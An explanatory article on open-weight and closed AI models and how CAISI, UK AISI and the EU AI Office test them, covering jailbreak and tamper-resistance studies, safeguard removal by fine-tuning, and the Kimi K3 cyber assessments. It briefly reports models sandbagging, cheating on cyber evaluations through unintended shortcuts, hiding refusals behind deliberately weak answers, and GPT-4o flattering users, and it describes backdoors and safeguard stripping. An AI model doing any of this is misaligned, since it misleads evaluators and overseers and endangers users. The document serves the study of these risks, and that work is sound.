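# Open-weight and closed AI models in government risk testing and regulation

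## Open weights, closed models and the bodies that test them

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send the model requests and receive answers. Government bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union examine both kinds for the help they could give to people such as hackers or someone trying to make a weapon. They treat the two differently because a developer keeps control of a closed model after release but gives up most control of an open-weight model by publishing its weights.

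### What weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random. During training, software feeds the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words and word fragments. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, which reported on open weights in 2024, describes the trained weights as the record of what the model has learned. The model's architecture (the layout of the calculations) and training method also affect how well it performs.

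A copy of a model's weights is a file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion weights. At about half a byte each, they take up some 60 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one high-end data-centre chip. Kimi K3, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and would take up well over a terabyte at the same precision.

### What someone with the weights can do

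An API customer sends text to the developer and receives text back. The developer runs the model, can keep a record of its use, and decides which version to run. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer or one rented from a cloud company, and the developer doesn't see how they use it. NTIA points to healthcare and finance, where firms can use a model on confidential records without sending them to the developer.

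Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to be able to run large models. A home computer cannot run a model the size of Kimi K3. Many people therefore use open-weight models through a hosting company's API. These models are still open-weight because anyone can download the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data to change how it behaves or what it is good at. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university on a language that the original training data hardly covered. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. People with the weights can also change a model without new data. They can store each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, remove weights that contribute little, or merge two models into one. Some closed developers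 sell fine-tuning through their API, but they run the training on their own servers, so they can inspect the data or refuse the job, and the customer never receives the altered weights.

Filters are programs, separate from the model itself, that a developer runs to check what goes in and what comes out. An API customer's requests have to pass through them, but a person running a downloaded model can leave them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial.

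A developer can retire a closed model, correct a fault in it for every user at once, or close a customer's account, but can do none of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Determined misusers can find a copy elsewhere. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator to receive a take-down request. NTIA notes, however, that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which can be served with legal orders. This becomes more important as models grow.

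### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, sets a stricter test in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, approved in autumn 2024 (InfoQ, 2024). The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it.

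A licence granting those freedoms is of limited use to someone who cannot see how the model was made, so the developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information". This means a description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and a list of where to get any data that is public or for sale. As a compromise, the developer does not have to hand over data that it cannot share.

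Few well-known models meet this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies Meta's Llama models as open-weight only, because their licences are restrictive and their training code has not been released. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under a very permissive licence but withheld the training data, so R1 does not meet the definition either. The EU AI Act has a different legal definition.

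### From fully closed to fully open

Some models are closed to everyone outside the company, some are released with all their data, and several arrangements fall in between. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, described six levels of access in 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven. The table combines the two.

| Release option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
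| Fully closed | No contact with the model | Google's Flamingo |
| App | A chat window or similar interface | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Access from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | A customised version that stays on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Vetted users only | Access for people or organisations the developer picks | Anthropic's Mythos, spring 2026 |
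| Downloadable weights, restrictive licence | The file, with conditions on its use | Meta's Llama 4 |
| Downloadable weights, permissive licence | The file, with few conditions, but no training data | DeepSeek R1 |
| Full release | Weights, code and training data, free of restrictions | EleutherAI's GPT-Neo |

A table makes the ranking of models by openness look more exact than it is. BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built together, came with its weights, data and code, but under a licence that forbids certain uses. Its release is more complete than DeepSeek R1's, but its licence is more restrictive. NTIA observed that licence conditions are also hard to enforce, because the developer cannot see who is breaking them.

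A developer can choose to vet who gets access to a model, whether it offers the model through an app, an API or a download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities and gave access to selected organisations instead. Vetting works fairly well for an API, because the developer can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it, but for a download it depends on every recipient keeping the file private.

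Developers can also open a model in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying possible harms as it went. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so K3 was in practice a closed model for 11 days.

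A developer can make a model more open at any time, but it cannot take the weights back once they are public. Anyone who obtained stolen weights would have the same access to them as if they had been published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

When a chatbot refuses to write an email that pretends to come from a bank and asks for the reader's password, the refusal is a model-level safeguard. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, and that tendency is stored in its weights along with everything else it learned.

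Now suppose the same person rewords the request until the model complies, and does this two hundred times in an afternoon. The company's monitoring software flags the pattern and staff close the account. Such monitoring is a system-level safeguard, as are filters on requests and answers. These safeguards operate outside the model, and they work only while the service is run by the developer or another company that chooses to maintain them.

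Closed developers increasingly combine trained refusals with monitoring, so that one can catch what the other misses. Neither is reliable alone, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, although the rate has been falling. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the file includes the trained refusals but not the monitoring, and anyone who has the file can try to train the refusals away. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters and account checks to its own service, but not to copies running elsewhere.

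### Who makes the leading models

As of December 2026, three American companies make the strongest closed models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT series) and Google (Gemini). Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also build models that the US government tests before release.

Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, lead in open weights. US government testers evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Alibaba develops the Qwen family. The OECD has listed France with the United States and China among the leading countries for open-weight development, and Mistral AI is the best-known French developer. Some companies develop both open and closed models, including OpenAI, which sells access to its best models and releases the gpt-oss weights for free.

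### The three testing bodies

The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It took that name in June 2025 when, as NIST told its advisers, the Commerce Secretary reformed the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows a White House campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign. The centre's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all appeared under the name CAISI.

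According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's mandate is to test for demonstrable national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. It works through voluntary agreements and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers were supplying versions with weakened safeguards for testing.

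In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary pre-release review, led by other agencies, of the models with the most advanced cyber abilities. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), states that its section on the review does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

CAISI has a small budget of $10 million a year, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft advice about measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

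**UK AISI.** The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has about eight times CAISI's budget. It tests models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and tries to break their safeguards. It also compares the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. The government founded it in 2023 as a research body with no statutory power to demand access to models, so it has relied on developers to let it test closed models before release.

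**The EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. For the most capable models, it is concerned with four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to reporting serious incidents to the office.

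Of the three bodies, only the Commission can legally enforce its requests. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing on the expert report, gives the same date. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

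## What each kind of access lets a tester find out

What a testing body can learn about a model depends on the kind of access it has. It may have the API that paying customers use, a version that the developer supplies with the safeguards switched off, or a copy of the weights. Two careful tests of the same model can produce very different scores because the testers had different access.

### Capability, safeguards and service

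Tests for dangerous abilities can measure what a model is able to do, how well its safeguards hold, and how the service built around it behaves.

A capability test tries to find the most a model can do, for example whether it can write code that exploits a flaw in a web browser. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". It includes rewording the instructions, giving the model tools such as a command line, and letting it work for longer. If the model refuses a task, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done it.

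In a safeguard test, the tester studies a model's refusals by trying to get harmful help despite its protections and recording how hard that is. UK AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, said that safeguards were improving but that every system the institute had tested was still open to some kind of bypass.

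A test of the deployed service covers what happens when a member of the public tries to misuse it. The tester might check whether the company's monitoring detects the misuse, how soon staff close the account, and whether the model behind the API is still the same as last month. An open-weight model may have a dozen such services, run by different hosting companies, as well as private copies that run outside any service.

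| Access | What the model can do | How well its safeguards hold | How the service behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Only what gets past the safeguards | Yes, but filters and trained refusals act together | Yes |
| Developer's version with safeguards off | Yes, as far as the tester's effort goes | Only by comparison with the public version | No |
| Weights | Yes, including after fine-tuning | Trained refusals only, including how easily someone can remove them | No |

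A tester using the public API sees the model, its trained refusals and the developer's filters working together. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a tester cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system. Developers also limit how many requests a customer can send. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says those limits can leave a tester with too few results for reliable statistics.

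A developer can remove these obstacles for a tester it trusts. It can turn off the filters, which leaves the trained refusals in place, or supply a "helpful-only" version, which never went through the training that makes a model refuse. "Safeguards off" can mean either, so it helps to know which the tester had. A tester who also runs the same tasks on the public version can work out how much difference the safeguards make.

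With the weights, a tester can also look inside the model and retrain it. But the tester cannot learn from the weights how well the developer's own service would catch someone misusing the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is able to do 60 out of 100 harmful tasks. (All the numbers here are invented.) Its safeguards block 90% of attempts, and they do so independently: they are just as likely to block a task the model could do as one it couldn't. A tester who tries each task once through the API will, on average, see it succeed at

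0.60 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.06,

or 6% of the tasks. Someone who has removed the safeguards gets 60%.

Suppose a model can do 60% of the test tasks, but its safeguards block 90% of attempts, so it scores 6%. A tester cannot work out the 60% from that score without knowing how much the safeguards blocked. A model that can do only 6% of the tasks and has no safeguards would get the same score, and so would a model that can do 12% and has safeguards that block half of all attempts.

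If testers can see which tasks a model refused, they can exclude those tasks when estimating its ability. If the model refuses 90 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 6 of the other 10, then 60% is a sensible estimate of its success rate, but a rough one, because 6 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. A model may also refuse less visibly, by giving a vague or deliberately weak answer that looks like a failure. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can more easily tell these hidden refusals from real failures if the developer lets them read the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

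It is generous to assume that which tasks the safeguards let through is independent of which tasks the model can do. The API score would be zero if they let through only tasks the model can't do, and 10% if they let through only tasks it can.

The example also assumes one attempt per task. If a misuser can try each task *n* times, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected score is 0.60 × (1 − 0.90ⁿ). That is 39% with ten tries and 53% with twenty. Closing the account after a few blocked requests prevents most of that rise, but a tester who tries each task only once will not find out whether the service does this.

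Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. Suppose an open-weight model can do 30% of the tasks and refuses none, while a closed model can do 60% but refuses most of them. Tested through their APIs, the open-weight model scores 30% and the closed model 6%. Those scores fairly describe what a casual misuser could get from each service, but they hide the closed model's greater capability. If the closed model's weights leaked, or its developer published them, the relevant figure would be 60%.

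### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails might succeed with different instructions, different tools or more computing power. However many attempts fail, another tester may still get more out of the same model.

The amount of computing a model can use during a test now greatly affects the result. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. UK AISI found that, until recently, raising the cap rarely changed the result because many models lost track of the task or could not recover from a mistake.

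That no longer holds. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, reports tests the institute ran after raising the token cap. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its short cyber tasks, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model it tested could finish a long simulated attack called The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

The institute also estimated the length of the longest task that a model completes four times out of five, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the cap increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a low cap also makes progress look slower than it is.

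Extra tokens don't help on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. UK AISI suggests that the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the tester has not found the model's limit, so the institute now tests models at several token budgets.

A model can also score low because it holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it. A score can also prove too low because people who download a model can fine-tune it, training it further on the skills the tester measured.

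A score can also be too high. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut the designers didn't intend may get credit for a skill it lacks. The lower bound holds only if the successes are real, and testers have to read the records of successful runs to check.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

CAISI and UK AISI ran into several of these problems in July 2026, when they jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 as a service and four days before it released the weights. They updated the results on 12 August.

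The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the two bodies ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, but it does not explain what the difficulty was. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight Moonshot model, covered software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning as well as cyber.

The testers compared K3 with the leading American closed models and with GLM-5.2, which had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model in June. The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

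| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench is a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks gives the model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Crashing the browser counts as early progress. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which means that the attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached that level on about half of the tasks. K3 never did, so its 32.2% score consists entirely of partial progress. K3 might still be capable of arbitrary code execution, because 41 failures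 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% if each task were an independent trial.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

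K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, using no more than 100 million tokens. Four closed models had already done so in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. K3's single success shows that it can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how reliably. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

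CAISI concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. They blocked few attempts or none, so K3's score through a hosted service was probably close to what it would have scored on the same tests with them removed.

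The testers disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which are switched on in the versions sold to the public. This was the right choice for comparing capabilities, but the table therefore overstates what an ordinary customer could have got from the American services that week. The table may also slightly understate what the American models can do, because any trained refusals were still in place.

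CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and K3's place on the centre's combined scale of cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are unnamed. Without their names, nobody outside the two bodies can check that half of the comparison.

### Tests after the weights came out

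By 25 November 2026, nearly four months after Moonshot published K3's weights, UK AISI had listed no second test of the model.

The closest thing to a retest is the institute's evaluation of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of K3 with further training. Moonshot launched it in October and published the weights in November. UK AISI published its evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December. The institute had built three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones, and used them to compare K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

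*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest of the three networks in three out of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few for that difference to be meaningful. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model got through the hardest network. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. The tests again had no human defenders, and the institute cautioned that the results don't show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

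*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran Mythos 5 with safeguards disabled but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through an API. Kimi's weights were already public, but the testers did not need them to remove safeguards because the model refused none of the tasks.

The December result is therefore also a lower bound. It doesn't show what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it for hacking, because testing that requires the weights or a developer's help. It also doesn't show how much the July assessment of K3 missed, since both the model and the networks had changed.

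### What closed developers give CAISI

For a closed model, a government tester that wants more than the public API usually has to ask the developer. CAISI does so through voluntary agreements with five companies. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The other three followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that both were still running.

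The agreements let CAISI test models before release, keep assessing them afterwards and do related research with the companies. NIST announced that the agreements also allow tests in classified settings and that specialists from other government departments can take part. Classified testing matters for nuclear or biological risks, where the test questions may be secret.

In late 2024, before the current arrangement, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 ahead of their release, as UK AISI recorded at the time.

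CAISI's testers can measure the 60% in the worked example directly when a developer removes the safeguards for them. However, NIST's announcement does not mention access to the weights or a minimum time for testing. The testers also have to rely on the developer to tell them accurately which version they have received and which protections are off.

Testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, testers mostly have to reuse existing tests, and they may not be able to rerun one that failed for technical reasons. With a longer period, the developer may have to delay its launch, and the model may change so much during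 testing that the tested version is not the one released.

CAISI can test a published open-weight model without the developer's agreement. It can download the file, keep the work secret from the developer and take as long as it likes. But CAISI usually starts testing after release, when a bad result can no longer stop anyone from getting the model.

### How much access an audit needs

Researchers disagree about how much a tester can learn without looking inside a model. With "black-box" access, such as through an API, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With "white-box" access, the tester can see and change everything inside the model, including the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model produces internally as it works on a request. "Grey-box" access falls in between, and might let the tester see the probability the model gave each possible next word.

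Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so questioning a model can reveal faults but can't rule them out. For example, if someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, known as a backdoor, a tester who doesn't happen to type that phrase will never notice. The results also depend heavily on which questions the tester thinks of, and a developer that knows the questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

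White-box access lets testers use the model's internal calculations to find inputs that make it fail, whereas black-box testers have to rely largely on trial and error. White-box testers can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has a harmful ability that it normally refuses to use, and study what it represents internally.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they each want to hear. If the auditor can only chat with it, the evidence against this suspicion is limited to examples in which the chatbot didn't do so. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can check whether they encode the user's politics at all. Finding no trace of the user's politics would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't slant its answers this way. The paper acknowledges that methods for reading activations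 are still imperfect, so this evidence has limits too.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because black-box tests work on any type of system, carry less risk of leaking secrets, and show how the system would behave in use. It does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because much depends on the purpose of the audit. If a city wants to know whether a recruitment tool treats women unfairly, black-box tests directly measure the behaviour that matters, which is how the tool acts in use. Casper and colleagues would reply that white-box methods are better at finding faults even in a system that the public will only use as a black box. If a government wants to know what people could do with a model once they have its weights, tests of the service with its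 safeguards in place do not measure that.

Later evidence has mostly strengthened the case for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which researchers altered a model's weights or activations and uncovered harmful abilities that questioning alone had missed. They also try to define "appropriate" access, a term the EU's code of practice uses but leaves undefined. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a model with a significant jump in ability. They suggest white-box access for a model whose abilities go well beyond those of any earlier model, or when the decision to release depends on the test result.

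Deeper access brings risks for a closed developer. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a real cyberattack, and even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Casper and colleagues propose letting testers run their own analyses remotely on the developer's servers, without receiving the weights, or having them work on site under confidentiality agreements. International inspectors already visit nuclear facilities on similar terms. They concede that nobody has yet designed a remote system that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit.

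### What weights add to independent scrutiny

A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone the white-box access that closed developers hesitate to give a few chosen testers. University researchers don't have to apply for this access or sign anything that limits what they publish.

They can also check other people's results. ExploitBench and K3's weights are both public, so a laboratory with enough computing power can rerun that part of the July assessment and see whether it also gets about 32%. It can't check the American models' average of 76.2%, because it doesn't know which models were tested and doesn't have the versions with safeguards disabled.

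Repeating a test properly requires the same model, but developers of closed models regularly update or retire them. A researcher who gets a different answer six months later may be testing a different system. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep that exact version indefinitely. UK AISI lists this among the benefits of open-weight models, along with safety research that is impossible without the weights, including some by its own Model Transparency team.

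Work on open models can reveal faults in closed ones too. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, then tried them on the closed one. Malicious attackers can use the same method.

Access to K3's weights is less equal in practice than its licence allows. The licence lets anyone use and modify the model, and TechInformed reports that its extra conditions apply mainly to hosting businesses and large commercial products. But many university departments could not afford to run a model of that size for long, let alone fine-tune it. Even repeating the ten runs on The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens an attempt, would be a substantial job.

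Testers can also learn little from weights about how a model came to be the way it is. They need access to the training data and records of the developer's decisions, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Casper and colleagues give the example of researchers who found child-abuse material in widely used sets of training images, which they could do because they had the data. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private.

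## Which safeguards survive publication

Refusal training and the removal of dangerous material from the training data are the only safeguards that shape a model's weights, so they are the only ones passed on to people who download the published weights.

| Safeguard | On a closed model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Staff can spot patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
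| Filters | Every request passes through them | The user can leave them out |
| Account bans | The developer can shut out a misuser | There is no account to close |
| Later patches | Every user gets the fix at once | Only users who download the new version get it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The copy keeps working |
| Refusal training | Users have to talk the model round | Users can also train the refusals away |
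| Dangerous material left out of training | The model has less to reveal | The same, until someone teaches it the missing material |

### Repair and recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but it could not have changed the copies on other people's machines. Most users would want the correction, but someone who found the fault useful would keep the old file.

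The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that stopping downloads still slows a published model's spread, and that a developer can hasten the model's decline by offering a safer replacement. The institute also recommends publishing filters alongside the weights. Anyone can switch the filters off, but they can prevent accidents and stop unskilled misusers, and companies can build them into their own products.

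### How quickly refusals come off

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of what it learned from its training text in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there. Someone with the weights therefore only has to undo the refusal training to use any dangerous abilities the model already has.

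In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how hard it is to remove safeguards from open-weight models. The newspaper's article, which The Irish Times also ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reports that removing them from Meta's Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poison that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

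The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. This is his own count, and many downloads may come from the same people or from researchers. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its open models before release. Meta declined to comment. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier.

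Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, created the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure which requests models comply with. The benchmark lists 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism. In a 2026 pilot, the organisation tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, including versions of Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. In each prompt, the user stated a wish to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose or claimed to be a researcher. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses. It sent each prompt once, with no follow-up questions or retries after a refusal, so a persistent user could probably have got more help.

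The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it in full. Around a third of all responses gave help with a weapon or an attack beyond what an ordinary web search would return. When the stated purpose changed from harm to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

Two of the 27 models were open-weight models that third parties had altered and posted on mainstream model-sharing sites. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Two models are too few to show how altered models behave in general. A model that complies may also give a wrong answer, and removing refusals can make a model less competent.

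According to the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds when someone with the weights tries to undo it. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning the protected model on material it is meant to refuse or not know, testing it at intervals, and recording how much training it takes to restore the unwanted ability.

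The result means little unless it includes both the tester's budget and how much of the skill returned. Researchers give the budget in training steps, tokens or computing cost. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, each batch held 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so 10,000 steps came to roughly 300 million tokens.

Researchers often judge whether the skill has returned by comparing the model with one that never had the safeguard. For example, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) counts how many tokens of medical text a protected model needs before it can predict such text as well as a model trained without filtering.

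An attack can also damage a model so badly that it would be of little use to someone who wanted to misuse it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, they could make the model Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests, but its score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

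The results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In independent tests of defences that developers add after the main training, the best result was only several hundred training steps, according to the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues.

Hossain and colleagues tried to test every model equally hard. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. Every model, including the five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters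 gave similar results.

One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model scored only about 18% on the general test with the defence, compared with 45% without it. Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests. A company that adapts a model to its own documents can therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

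### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals are easy to undo because the model still has the underlying knowledge, so a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford tested this in 2025 by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text.

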